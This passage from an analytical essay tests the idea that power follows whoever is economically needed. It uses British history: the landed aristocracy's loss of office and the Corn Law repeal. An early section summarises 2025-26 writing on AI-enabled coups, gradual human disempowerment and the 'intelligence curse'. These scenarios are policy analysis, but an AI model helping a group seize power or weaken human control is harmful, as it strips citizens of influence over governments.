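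Those laws complicate the view that people lose power when nobody needs their work. In Mississippi, the proportion of eligible Black people registered to vote rose from about 7 percent in 1965 to about 60 percent two years later, while machines were taking over the harvest and many families were losing their work and homes. Black people there gained rights partly because they had organised and taken great risks, and partly because northern voters, judges and the federal government had their own reasons to support them. People whom employers no longer need may still do well if they have powerful allies.

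### The arguments of 2025

Several writers argued in 2025 that AI could remove the need for people on a much larger scale. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments. A ruler who lives on oil money has little financial reason to build schools, because the revenue doesn't come from educated workers. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to treat people the same way. They think the effect would be stronger with AI, because an oil state still needs soldiers and officials, and its oil will eventually run out.

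Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies supplied similar shares elsewhere, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Norway, however, has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant and is one of the best-governed countries in the world. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that many countries could copy Norway. Oman, an autocracy, is harder to explain. Its income per person from natural resources was similar to Equatorial Guinea's, but by 2010 only 9 in every 1,000 Omani children were dying young, down from 159 in 1971, while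 most people in Equatorial Guinea remained extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to credible threats of revolt, which led some Gulf rulers to build welfare states. But *The Intelligence Curse* argues that rulers can later withdraw such benefits, and that AI would help states detect and defeat revolts.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to look after their citizens. It overstates the comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

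*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that governments and markets serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. In the United States, for instance, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. States likewise depend on citizens for taxes, administration and defence. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the people they come from may have nobody willing to protect it.

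Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI systems did this work, governments would drift away from what citizens want, even if nobody planned it. Countries that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind their rivals, as might companies that insisted on human workers. Drago and Laine mostly expect human elites to benefit, at least for some time, but Kulveit and colleagues think even those elites could lose control, because AI systems would be making too many decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise.

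Others worry about a deliberate seizure of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wanted to rule by force has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could reduce that need. They warn about both heads of government and the leaders of AI companies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse also list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI among the main dangers of very fast progress. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. They think agreements to share power are feasible only before such progress begins, because afterwards whoever was ahead would have little reason to sign.

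### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites and the Swing riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers smashed threshing machines, and expects AI to provoke organised resistance too. AI has already led to hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won limits on how studios could use AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were.

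Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but they expect governments with advanced AI to be able to stop it before it has much effect. Jedlička's examples give mixed evidence on whether resistance would still work. Soldiers crushed the Luddites. The writers won because the studios could not yet make films and television without them, so their success supports the view that power comes from being needed. The Swing riots are better evidence for Jedlička, since machines were replacing the rioters. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Disorder can frighten even a government that does not need the rioters' work, as in Acemoglu's account of why elites extend the vote. Jedlička grants that a failed revolt can also strengthen those already in power.

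### Votes without leverage

If power follows whoever is needed, voters will lose influence as AI replaces workers and soldiers, even if every election takes place on time. Strikes will cost employers less, governments will get more of their money from a few companies, and fewer people will be in a position to refuse an order. Whoever commands the AI systems will gain the influence that others lose. That could be a company, if the government depends on its systems and cannot replace them, or a government that runs its own systems or can compel companies to obey. The view does not predict whether companies or governments will end up in control.

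While this happens, some people will be needed more than before, such as chip engineers, AI researchers and the electricians who build data centres. They may have a period of power like the miners' between the 1880s and the 1920s. It could be short, because a company with spare computing capacity in another country can copy a trained model there and run it, much as oil companies redirected their tankers.

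Norway shows what evidence against the prediction would look like. If governments that lived mainly on AI revenue kept holding competitive elections and paying for good schools and hospitals for a generation, that would be strong evidence against the view. A few good years would be much weaker evidence, because workers could keep winning disputes until shortly before they lost the power to win any. In the invented coal strike, the government made the same concession whether oil could replace none of the coal or more than half of it.

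## How quickly lost wealth became lost office: the British landed aristocracy

By the 1870s, estates of more than 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England, according to the economic historian Eric Jones. Landowners and their relatives filled most of the House of Commons, nearly all of the House of Lords and more than half the cabinet. Fifty years later they were a small minority in the Commons, and farmers were buying the land they had rented. Cheap foreign grain had cut rents, but in the same period nearly all men had gained the vote, taxes on inherited estates had risen steeply, and a world war had killed many heirs. Historians still disagree about which of these caused the aristocracy's decline, and some doubt that it declined as much as it seems to have.

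### Cheap grain from across the Atlantic

Wheat became cheaper in two stages. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, so foreign grain could enter almost free of duty. From about 1870, railways across the American plains and steamships on the Atlantic cut the cost of transporting it. In *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024) found that the price of wheat relative to grazing products such as beef, butter and wool fell by about 15 percent between 1846 and 1871, and by another 26 percent by 1901. The Americas supplied 17 percent of Britain's imported wheat in 1846, 43 percent in 1871 and 95 percent in 1901. The second price fall better shows the effect of technology, because the first owed much to the repeal.

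Western England is better suited to grass and eastern England to wheat, so soil and climate determined how exposed a parish was to American competition. Heblich and colleagues collected figures on population, jobs and property values for more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales between 1801 and 1901. They compared each parish with its own past, after subtracting changes common to all parishes that year. Wheat and grass parishes followed the same trend in the first half of the century, so an older decline is unlikely to explain the later gap between them. By 1901 the wheat parishes had fallen 18 percent behind the others in population and 24 percent behind in property values.

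The 24 percent is a gap between places, not the amount by which landlords as a class became poorer. To estimate what happened to rents, Heblich and colleagues built a model of the economy and changed only the price of grain. In the model, rents fell by about 10 percent in the parishes best suited to wheat and rose by about 10 percent in those least suited to it, partly because people left the first group for the second. In the 2025 version of the paper, Heblich and colleagues found a modest gain for the country as a whole and much larger shifts in who earned what.

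Actual rents fell further, probably because bad harvests and imported meat hurt farmers too. The geographer David Grigg put the average fall at 29 percent between 1877 and 1901. On the Holkham estate in Norfolk, in wheat country, rents fell by 45 percent between 1873 and 1894, and even then the owner struggled to find tenants. Landowners with coal or urban land were far better off. Income from the Earl of Carnarvon's estate at Shelford in Nottinghamshire rose from just over £10,000 in 1919 to £16,675 by 1924, because the rent from a colliery there more than doubled.

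Farming had also been shrinking as a share of the economy for decades before American grain arrived. By the usual estimates, it produced about a third of national income in 1801, a fifth in 1851 and around 6 percent in 1901. The delay between economic and political decline therefore depends on which technology is used as the starting point. Industry had overtaken farming by about the 1820s, and landowners governed for about sixty more years. They lost their majority in the Commons within about fifteen years of American grain arriving in quantity in the 1870s.

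### Who sat in the Commons and the cabinet

In the late 1840s, even a talented politician almost had to own land to lead the Conservative Party. Benjamin Disraeli was about to lead the party in the Commons and had no country estate, so the Duke of Portland's family lent him money to buy one.

Counts of landed MPs depend on who qualifies. Roughly three quarters of MPs in the 1850s and 1860s were landed if the sons, brothers and sons-in-law of landowners are included. Rosser (2009) identified 160 men in the Parliament of 1852–57 who worked in business or had done so, about a quarter of the House. In *Did political establishment change*, the history blogger richardjohnbr (2011) classifies the MPs of 1885 by occupation as 16 percent landowners, 12 percent military men, 32 percent lawyers and other professionals, and 38 percent men from industry and commerce. This method would count an earl's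 younger son who became a barrister as a lawyer, so the landed share was higher than 16 percent. Historians who count by family as well as occupation still tend to treat 1885 as the election at which landowners lost their majority.

Acemoglu and Robinson gave a much later date, writing that the landed gentry still made up most MPs well into the 1920s. This suited their argument that Britain's rulers were secure enough to let industry grow. Election results make a landed majority almost impossible. After most of Ireland became independent, the Commons had 615 seats, so a majority was 308. Labour won 287 seats in 1929, so nearly all of the other 328 MPs would have had to be landed. In 1924, the Conservatives' best year of the decade, about three quarters of their 412 MPs would have had to be landed.

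Family records support the same conclusion. *Estimating Peerage Effects* (Besley, Dann and colleagues, 2025) matched about 10,500 MPs who had sat since 1831 to genealogies of the British aristocracy. Counting each MP once for every Parliament they sat in, about 23 percent of Conservatives had a titled parent or grandparent, compared with fewer than 2 percent of Labour MPs. These figures leave out squires without titles, but including them could hardly have tripled the Conservative figure.

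Acemoglu and Robinson's claim is roughly true of the Commons before 1885. The error matters little to their model, since landowners did control Parliament when it approved the first railways, but it overstates the political delay by about forty years.

The cabinet changed later than the Commons. In 1928 the political scientist Harold Laski counted ministers from titled families, and the table gives his results, rounded.

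| Period | Cabinet ministers from titled families | Changes in the same years |
|---|---|---|
| 1801–31 | Nearly three quarters | Industry overtakes farming |
| 1832–66 | Just under two thirds | First Reform Act, repeal of the Corn Laws |
| 1867–84 | About 60 percent | Second and Third Reform Acts, rents begin to fall |
| 1885–1905 | Just under 60 percent | Landowners lose their majority in the Commons |
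| 1906–16 | About half | The Lords lose their veto |
| 1917–24 | About a quarter | Nearly all men can vote, and great estates sell land |

Counting titles can also be misleading. Nine of the 19 men in Lord Salisbury's cabinet of 1895 sat in the House of Lords, but four of the nine were lawyers who had received their titles in the previous ten years or so.

The cabinet probably lagged behind the Commons because aristocrats entered Parliament young. Besley and colleagues found that MPs with a titled parent or grandparent first entered the Commons at about 36 on average, compared with about 44 for other MPs. A gap of more than six years remained after allowing for school and university. MPs from titled families were also about 3 percentage points more likely to reach the cabinet in any one Parliament, but allowing for education, age and length of service cut this advantage roughly in half. Arthur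 Balfour, for instance, became an MP in 1874 at the age of 25, for a borough where his uncle, Lord Salisbury, had great influence. He succeeded his uncle as prime minister in 1902, 17 years after landowners became a minority in the Commons.

### Three Reform Acts

The Reform Act of 1832 took seats away from "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies that a patron could often control, and gave seats to industrial towns. It brought the electorate to about 650,000 men. The Act may even have strengthened landlords in the countryside, because it gave the vote to tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent. Men voted in public until 1872, so landlords could see how their tenants voted, and most could evict a tenant at six months' notice.

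The Act of 1867 enlarged the electorate far more. The number of registered voters in England, Scotland and Wales rose by 97 percent between 1865 and 1868, with average increases of 152 percent in the boroughs and 47 percent in the counties. Most of the new voters were urban workers, including unskilled men.

Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle (2014), in *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy*, used this jump to test whether widening the vote pushed aristocrats out of politics. The electorate grew much more in some constituencies than in others. If the new voters turned against aristocratic MPs, those MPs should have disappeared fastest from the places with the most new voters. The study examined the backgrounds of MPs and the make-up of the cabinet, and found that the reform had no effect on the aristocracy's political role. Laski had reached the same conclusion in 1928, but without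 a method that could separate the effect of the reform from other differences between places.

*Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote* (Berlinski and Dewan 2010), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, shows how the method works. It mostly compares boroughs that kept the same boundaries and number of seats between the elections of 1865 and 1868, where little had changed except the number of voters. The Act made politics more competitive. Where the electorate grew most, fewer seats went uncontested, more Liberals stood, and sitting MPs were less likely to run again. But the Liberals' share of votes and seats rose no faster there than elsewhere, so the Act gave neither party an advantage.

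The method can miss an effect that was the same everywhere. Suppose the electorate triples in one borough and grows by half in another, and party managers in London react to the Act by picking fewer earls' sons for both. The two boroughs change in the same way, so the comparison finds no effect, even though the Act caused the change. The result is therefore good evidence that new working-class voters did not throw out aristocrats locally, but weaker evidence that the Act made no difference to the aristocracy.

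These voters may have cared more about the party than the man. *Victorian Voting* (Dewan, Meriläinen and Tukiainen, 2019) used poll books, which recorded how each man voted before the secret ballot, to follow individual voters from one election to the next. It found that most people were already voting for parties rather than particular candidates by 1867, and that the new working-class voters sided with the Liberals. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the lack of any extra Liberal gain in the places with the most new voters, a result from another paper that Dewan co-wrote. Either way, a landowner with the right party label could still win, and he had an advantage over poorer men because MPs had no salary. Thompson noted in *Land and Politics in England in the Nineteenth Century* that by 1885 Parliament was well on the way to enacting the demands of the Chartists, the working-class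 reformers of the 1830s and 1840s. But it did not meet their demand for payment of MPs until 1911.

Landowners lost their majority after several changes in quick succession. A law of 1883 capped what candidates could spend. The Third Reform Act of 1884 gave most farm workers the vote, which they could cast by secret ballot. A law of 1885 replaced most two-member constituencies with single-member ones, so local parties could no longer pair a squire with a businessman. Rents were falling at the same time, and no study has cleanly separated the effects of these changes.

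In 1886 William Gladstone, the Liberal leader, proposed a separate parliament for Ireland, and most of the great landowners in his party left it. Until then landed families had been strong in both parties, so a change of government had replaced some landowners with others. Besley and colleagues found that, over the whole period since 1831, Liberal MPs were about as likely as Conservatives to have titled parents or grandparents. After 1886 most landed families depended on the Conservatives, and when the Liberals won by a landslide in 1906, the governing party owed those families very little.

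Cheap grain may also have made MPs less afraid of a wider electorate. Basu and Boix (2022) used MPs' votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918 to estimate how far each MP wanted to extend it. Their theory is that politicians resist extending the vote more when inequality is high, because poor new voters would then want very different policies from existing voters. They concluded that falling inequality and the First World War were crucial to British democracy. Imported wheat probably contributed to the fall in inequality, since it lowered the price of bread and cut some of the largest incomes in the country.

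Ansell and Samuels, by contrast, thought that high income inequality encouraged democracy. They were explaining why the newly rich demand power, while Basu and Boix were explaining why people who already hold power might share it, so both explanations could be right about Britain at different times.

### Death duties and the Lords' veto

In 1894 a Liberal government replaced several lighter inheritance taxes with an estate duty that rose with the size of the fortune, to 8 percent on those above £1 million. If an estate passes to an heir every thirty years, 8 percent is a little under 0.3 percent a year, a small loss compared with the fall in rents. Later budgets raised the rates several times, and the 1919 budget set 40 percent on estates of £2 million or more. On the same thirty-year basis, that is about 1.7 percent a year, or roughly half of what land then earned. Heavy death duties came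 after the landed majority had gone, so they cannot have caused its loss.

They did help cause the fight over the Lords' veto. The Lords had thrown out a bill for Irish self-government in 1893 by 419 votes to 41, and after 1906 they blocked or wrecked several more Liberal measures. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher death duties, a new tax on large incomes and a 20 percent tax on increases in land value, payable when the owner sold or died. By long custom the Lords did not reject budgets, but they rejected this one by 350 votes to 75. The Liberals lost many seats in the election of January 1910 but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords then let the budget through. The government next demanded an end to the veto.

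A second election in December gave almost the same result. King George V had privately agreed to create enough Liberal peers to pass the bill, possibly several hundred. Faced with this threat, many Conservative peers stayed away and a few voted with the government. The Parliament Act passed the Lords in August 1911 by 131 votes to 114. It limited the Lords' power to delay most bills to two years, and tax bills to one month.

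According to *Landownership in Edwardian England and Wales* (Short, 1986), the land tax that started the quarrel was highly controversial, landowners won several court cases against it, and Parliament repealed it in 1920. By then Lloyd George was prime minister, leading a coalition in which most MPs were Conservatives. The peers had given up their veto in a fight over a tax that raised little and lasted ten years. They would probably have kept the veto for some time longer if they had let the budget pass in 1909.

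### The claim that a quarter of England changed hands

The great land sales came last. In 1921 the *Estates Gazette*, a trade paper for property agents, announced that about a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands* (2016) puts that at 6 to 8 million acres, if the figure was accurate. Thompson used the estimate in his 1963 book on landed society, and other writers took it from him. Nairn's *Landed England* repeated the claim that this was the greatest transfer of land since Henry VIII closed the monasteries.

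The estimates are hard to reconcile. England has about 32 million acres and Wales about 5 million, so a quarter of their combined area would be more than 9 million acres. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* gives about 6 million acres as the generally accepted figure, but for 1910 to 1921, a period three times as long. There is no good official record either. When an MP asked in 1928 how much farmland had been sold since 1920, the minister of agriculture replied that he had no information (Hansard 1928).

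A transfer of a quarter of the land in four years also means little unless we know how much normally changed hands. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Clause 27*, one MP assumed that land changed hands at least every 25 years. At that rate, 16 percent would change hands in any four years, presumably including inheritance. A quarter would then be only about one and a half times the normal rate.

In 2007 the historians John Beckett and Michael Turner re-examined the evidence and argued that a quarter was much too high. Thompson replied in the same issue of the *Agricultural History Review*, defending his view that the transfer was exceptional.

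Figures on farm ownership may be more conclusive than figures on sales. According to official estimates, farmers owned about 11 percent of the farmland of England and Wales just before the war and 36 percent in 1927. The estimates are rough, but the increase comes to something like 7 million acres, which is within the range implied by the *Estates Gazette*. The trade paper was probably close to right about the amount of land but wrong about the speed, because the change took about 13 years. Most of the buyers were sitting tenants.

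Landowners had good financial reasons to sell. Acts of 1882 and 1890 allowed the current holder of a family estate to sell land that earlier generations had tied up in trusts, so long as the money stayed in the trust. An estate that brought in £10,000 a year in rent and sold for 25 times its annual rent would have raised £250,000. In the 5 percent government bonds of 1917, that money would have earned £12,500 a year, without the expense of maintaining farm buildings. But owners could have made similar calculations in the 1890s, when few of them sold.

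*Michael Thompson*, Daunton's (2020) memoir of the historian, explains Thompson's argument that landowners offered little land for sale because owning it gave them influence as well as rent. Once tenants had the secret ballot and farm workers had the vote, an estate no longer delivered a seat in Parliament. Cannadine judged that by 1900 land was no longer a political asset and was becoming a political liability. Sales rose sharply from 1910, the year the land tax became law. On this reading, landowners sold because they had already lost power, which reverses Harrington's order of events.

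Landowners' explanations for selling may not be reliable. The Conservative politician Walter Long told his tenants in 1910 that landowners without other income had to sell. Thompson called this "mendacious" in the notes to *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century*, because Long was a railway director, chaired a brewery company and owned property in Canada.

Landlords clearly lost political power in Ireland before they lost their land. Tenants organised against them from 1879, and after 1884 outvoted them almost everywhere outside the north-east. In 1903 the government began to lend tenants the full price of their farms and to pay landlords a 12 percent bonus for selling. Most Irish farmers owned their land by the early 1920s. The landlords got good terms because they sold while a Conservative government full of landowners was in office in London. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes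 that a fallen elite cannot collect compensation, and the Irish landlords avoided this problem by selling before their allies lost power.

### Collapse or survival

Cannadine argued that the British landed class collapsed between the 1870s and the 1930s, losing wealth, power and prestige together. Thompson and W. D. Rubinstein, a historian of the very rich, thought much more of the wealth survived. All the ducal estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, but only four of the 26 disappeared.

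Thompson collected predictions of the aristocracy's ruin that did not come true. In 1885 the eighth Duke of Marlborough said that half the land of England would be for sale the next day if anyone wanted to buy it. In 1919 his son warned in *The Times* that the new death duties would make it impossible for heirs to carry on. Seventy years later the eleventh duke still lived in Blenheim Palace with 11,500 acres, about half of what the eighth duke had owned, and was among the 200 richest people in Britain.

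Rothery studied families well below the rank of duke, using the wills of 250 gentry landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. They left an average of about £78,000 each in personal wealth, and the totals held up through the farming depression, which Rothery attributes to a move out of land and into safer investments. The sample over-represents richer families, though, and prices roughly doubled during the First World War, which inflates the later figures. Until 1926 the records also left out property held in family trusts, so they could include a family's growing shares but omit its shrinking estate.

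Rubinstein's evidence has a similar weakness. He found that the number of high-value estates passing to heirs each year rose by half between 1910 and 1929. Prices rose by more than half over the same period, so inflation alone might explain the increase by pushing more estates above the value threshold.

Thompson did not think that keeping their fortunes meant aristocrats had kept their power. In the *London Review of Books* in 1987, he found it "inherently improbable" that the aristocracy had adapted easily to losing its supremacy, and he titled the last of his four lectures on the twentieth century "Prestige without power?". Cannadine and Thompson therefore agree more about the aristocracy's politics than about its wealth. The better-off landowners could sell farms and buy shares within a few years, but they could not buy back a safe seat in the Commons.

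Landowners did keep some influence in a new form. *England Changing Hands* describes how the Country Landowners Association, which they founded in 1907, became an important voice in debates with the government over farming. Some also kept local office. James Herbert Benyon, who owned about 18,000 acres in Berkshire, Hampshire and Essex, was Lord Lieutenant of Berkshire, the Crown's representative in the county, from 1901 to 1935. He also chaired its elected council for many years.

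### What cost them office

Of the four views, the one that incumbents decide the outcome fits this case best, at least until 1885. Landowners who held a majority in Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and each time they kept most of the offices for years afterwards. They also took in new wealth. Daunton reports Thompson's finding that rich businessmen who bought land were better at keeping their firms going than those who didn't, so businessmen had their own reasons to join the gentry. Widening the vote and taking in new wealth can explain most of the sixty years in which landowners governed an industrial country.

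Acemoglu's theory fits events after 1885 much less well than earlier ones. The concessions were hard to reverse, as it predicts, but it also depends on an elite that can see when to give way. In 1909 the peers rejected a budget they could have tolerated, and two years later they lost their veto.

By Laski's counts, aristocratic membership of the cabinet fell most steeply during and just after the First World War. About one in five of the peers and peers' sons who served died, compared with about one in eight of all who served. Lloyd George brought businessmen into his wartime government, and in 1918 the electorate grew from under 8 million to more than 21 million. Labour, which had almost no aristocratic MPs, replaced the Liberals as the Conservatives' main rival. The war probably did more than cheap grain to end aristocratic government, though the Conservatives had already lost the Lords'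 veto and the aristocracy its majority in the Commons.

The view that power follows the productive asset correctly predicts the direction of the change but mostly not its timing. Falling grain prices weakened landowners in the 1870s and 1880s, and they lost their majority soon after, but at least three changes in electoral law came in between. Combining the parish data of Heblich and colleagues with MPs' biographies would give a sharper test. If cheap grain caused the political decline, landed MPs should have disappeared sooner from wheat counties than from grazing counties with similar electorates. The view also implies that factory owners would take over, but lawyers and other professional men held almost a third of the seats in 1885, nearly as many as men from industry and commerce.

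The state curbed landowners' power with taxes and the Parliament Act, but landowners had run the state for centuries, and it could act against them only after voters had put other people in charge. The view that the state takes control in the end fits this case poorly because it assumes that government is separate from the owners.

The war and the vote of 1918 are good evidence that power comes from being needed, but the farm workers who gained the vote in 1884 are evidence against it. They had no mass war to give them bargaining power, and their employers needed fewer of them every year. The area under grain in Britain shrank by 29 percent between 1871 and 1901 as farmers converted fields to grass.

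## What new wealth could buy: the Lancashire cotton masters

In 1846 a Parliament of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept up their rents. Cotton masters had led the campaign for repeal, yet hardly any of them became ministers. The cotton masters also influenced tariffs in India, their largest export market. For decades, until they lost this influence in 1917, British governments made sure that tariffs there did not favour Indian mills over Lancashire's.

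### How cotton made its owners rich

By the economic historian Stanley Chapman's estimates, a hand spinner in eighteenth-century India needed about 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, which drew out and twisted many threads at once, cut this to about 2,000 hours around 1780. Richard Roberts's self-acting mule of 1825 cut it to about 135. Cheap yarn at first made more work for people weaving at home, but power looms later replaced them. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 250,000 in 1850.

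A master who installed a better machine before his rivals did could sell at a price that still reflected their higher costs. Once they caught up, the price fell, and he had to sell far more cloth to earn the same profit. British customers could not buy that much, so the masters depended on foreign buyers. Around 1830 cotton goods made up about half the value of British exports, the highest share they ever reached. In 1913 they still made up about a quarter.

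The most successful cotton family did reach the top of politics. The first Sir Robert Peel, who printed and spun cotton near Bury, employed about 15,000 people at his peak. He bought an estate in Staffordshire, sat in Parliament for the nearby town of Tamworth, and sent his son to Harrow and Oxford. By the time that son, also Sir Robert, repealed the Corn Laws as Conservative prime minister, he was a landowner himself and led a party of landowners.

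### What the Corn Laws did

The law of 1815 banned wheat imports until the British price reached about 80 shillings a quarter (roughly the amount one person ate in a year). According to Heblich and colleagues, the ports stayed closed to foreign wheat until 1825, except for some months between 1816 and 1819. In 1828 Parliament replaced the ban with a sliding scale, a duty that fell as the British price rose. Peel cut the duty by more than half in 1842.

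Mill owners complained that expensive bread forced them to pay higher wages than their foreign competitors. They also complained that foreigners who could not sell grain to Britain had less money to spend on British cloth.

Many workers suspected that the masters wanted cheap bread only so that they could cut wages. The leading economists of the day gave them some reason to think so by teaching that wages tend to settle near the cost of keeping a worker alive. If that were true, cheaper bread would lower wages, and the employers would keep the gain.

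### The Anti-Corn Law League

Manchester merchants and manufacturers founded an Anti-Corn Law Association in 1838 and turned it into a national League the next year. Its best-known leaders were Richard Cobden, who owned a calico-printing business, and John Bright, whose family spun cotton in Rochdale.

Subscriptions, mostly from northern businessmen, funded the League. It set out to raise £50,000 in the winter of 1842–43, £100,000 a year later and £250,000 at the end of 1845. A meeting in Manchester in December 1845 raised about £60,000 in a couple of hours, enough to pay about 2,300 mill workers for a year at ten shillings a week.

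The League spent some of the money on travelling lecturers and printing. The penny post, introduced in 1840, made it cheap to send pamphlets to voters, and the League distributed about nine million in 1843. Its agents also added supporters to the electoral registers and challenged the names of opponents. Anyone who owned freehold property worth 40 shillings a year could vote in a county, so from 1844 Cobden urged supporters to buy small plots. This was a legal way to turn money into votes in constituencies that landlords considered their own.

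Every mill owner would gain from repeal whether or not he had paid for the campaign, so each had a reason to leave the paying to others. The economists Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison credited the League with solving this problem for the cotton trade. Another economist, William Grampp, objected that the League's leaders were radical reformers, not businessmen lobbying for profit. Irwin (1989), in *Political Economy and Peel's Repeal of the Corn Laws*, thought this objection hard to reconcile with Cobden's admission that most of them had started out believing they had "some distinct class interest in the question".

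### Why landowners voted for repeal

By one estimate, about 80 percent of the MPs elected in 1841 came from the landowning aristocracy and gentry. In 1844 the Conservatives voted 308 to 1 against even considering repeal of the Corn Laws. Two years later, in the same Parliament, 114 of them supported repeal.

Blight ruined much of the Irish potato crop in the autumn of 1845, and Peel asked his cabinet to give up the Corn Laws. The cabinet split, and he resigned in December. Lord John Russell, who led the opposition Whigs and had just come out for repeal, could not form a government, so Peel returned within two weeks. According to West (2025), in *Why Disraeli deserved political oblivion for splitting Peel's Conservatives*, he had lost only one minister, Lord Stanley. His bill phased out most of the duty over three years and offered landowners government loans to improve their farms. The Commons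 passed it in May 1846 by 327 votes to 229, so it would have failed if 50 of Peel's followers had changed sides. The Lords passed it on 25 June. That night, angry Conservatives helped the opposition defeat Peel on an Irish bill, and he resigned for good.

Irwin traced Peel's change of mind through his speeches and letters. Peel had long accepted free trade in most goods, but not in grain. He had read the economists closely and complained that they contradicted one another. After cutting tariffs in 1842, he watched prices and wages for three years and concluded that wages did not follow the price of food, so cheap bread would leave workers better off. Peel's speeches of 1846 are weak evidence by themselves, because a politician who has backed down may claim that the facts changed his mind. The private notes of his colleague William Gladstone are better evidence. Gladstone wrote that early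 in 1843 Peel already doubted whether he could go on defending the Corn Laws on principle, and that by the end of that year he expected the next change to be total repeal.

This makes the famine an unlikely cause of repeal, though it determined the timing. If Peel had still believed in protection, he could have suspended the duties until the next good harvest. Irwin adds that reports in 1845 seem to have exaggerated the damage to the crop. Even so, the blight returned in 1846, and about a million people died in the years that followed.

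Fear of unrest also fits the dates badly. The worst strikes and the League's largest demonstrations came in 1842 and 1843, when Peel stood firm, and the country was calmer by the time he gave way. On Acemoglu's theory, a frightened elite should concede during the unrest. Peel may instead have wanted to act before the next bad harvest caused more of it, and he did count the "tranquility" of the country among the benefits of cheap food. The dates alone can't show whether that was his motive.

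Peel's reasons cannot explain why more than a hundred landowners followed him. They did so partly out of loyalty, and the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey has examined whether what they and their neighbours owned also influenced them.

### Schonhardt-Bailey's test

Landowners had invested outside farming for centuries, but coal, iron and above all railways gave them much more to invest in after 1830. Schonhardt-Bailey (1991), in *Specific factors, capital markets, portfolio diversification and free trade*, cites estimates that landowners and gentlemen made up 18 percent of subscribers to the railway companies launched in 1844–45, and 28 percent from 1820 to 1844. Railway companies also paid about twice the market price, on average, for the land they crossed, because a legal fight would have cost more. Some gentry families drew half their income from minerals.

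As an invented example, suppose repeal would cut farm rents by 10 percent. A landowner with £9,000 a year from farms and £1,000 from mines and shares would lose £900, and his other income would have to nearly double to make up for it. If he instead had £5,000 from each, a 10 percent rise in his income from mines and shares would cover the loss. Landowners in this second position only had to stop fighting for protection, even if they had no enthusiasm for free trade.

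Schonhardt-Bailey first tested whether MPs' own investments had changed enough to explain the vote, and found that they had changed too slowly. She then turned to their constituents. For each county she used income tax returns to calculate

diversification = (income from trade and manufacturing − income from rural land) ÷ all taxed income

A county with a total of 100, of which 15 came from trade and 45 from rural land, would score −0.30. For boroughs, she counted urban rents together with trade. In a small sample she drew from the death duty registers, the proportion of people who owned stocks and shares rose from 3.7 percent of those who died in 1830 to 12.5 percent of those who died in 1850.

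She used these scores to predict how MPs voted, allowing for their party, the local economy in the early 1830s, and the effect of the 1832 Reform Act on their seat. MPs from more diversified places were more likely to vote for repeal. In the tax data for the first vote on the bill in 1846, the estimated effect was 3.6 times its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually look for a ratio of at least about two. The link between party and vote was stronger, with a ratio of 7.5.

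The result supports her theory less than it seems to. A county's score rises when a squire buys railway shares, but also when a stranger opens a mill and the squire buys nothing. She added the death duty sample for this reason, but it had only 162 people in one year and 184 in the other. The tax scores for the 1846 votes also come from 1856, by which time repeal could have altered them. Her theory is about change over time, but her measures of change gave weak results, with the sign differing between counties and boroughs. The safest conclusion is that MPs from places that depended on trade voted for free trade.

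*Ideology, party and interests in the British Parliament of 1841–47* (Schonhardt-Bailey, 2003) explains why Peel's followers waited until 1846 to support free trade. Their districts already leaned more towards free trade than those of other Conservatives, but they had been voting with their party. In 1846 they began to vote as their constituents would have wished. According to *One case to rule them all* (2009), a review of Schonhardt-Bailey's later book, they nevertheless justified their votes as the independent judgement of men acting for the good of the nation. Their stated reasons may therefore not explain their votes, and the same caution applies to Peel's speeches.

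McKeown's *Politics of Corn Law Repeal and Theories of Commercial Policy* (1989) also found that MPs' votes were linked to their own interests and those of their constituents. But it noted that most of the new votes for repeal came from Peel's followers and the Irish MPs who wanted their own parliament, and that neither group's economic circumstances had changed much in so few years. Stigler, the theorist of regulatory capture, believed that Britain would have moved to free trade even if Peel had been stupid and Cobden a hopeless speaker. He may have been right about the eventual outcome, but without Peel the Conservatives, who voted 308 to 1 against repeal in 1844, would probably have held out for some years longer, helped by good harvests in some of those years.

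### Did the mill owners ever govern?

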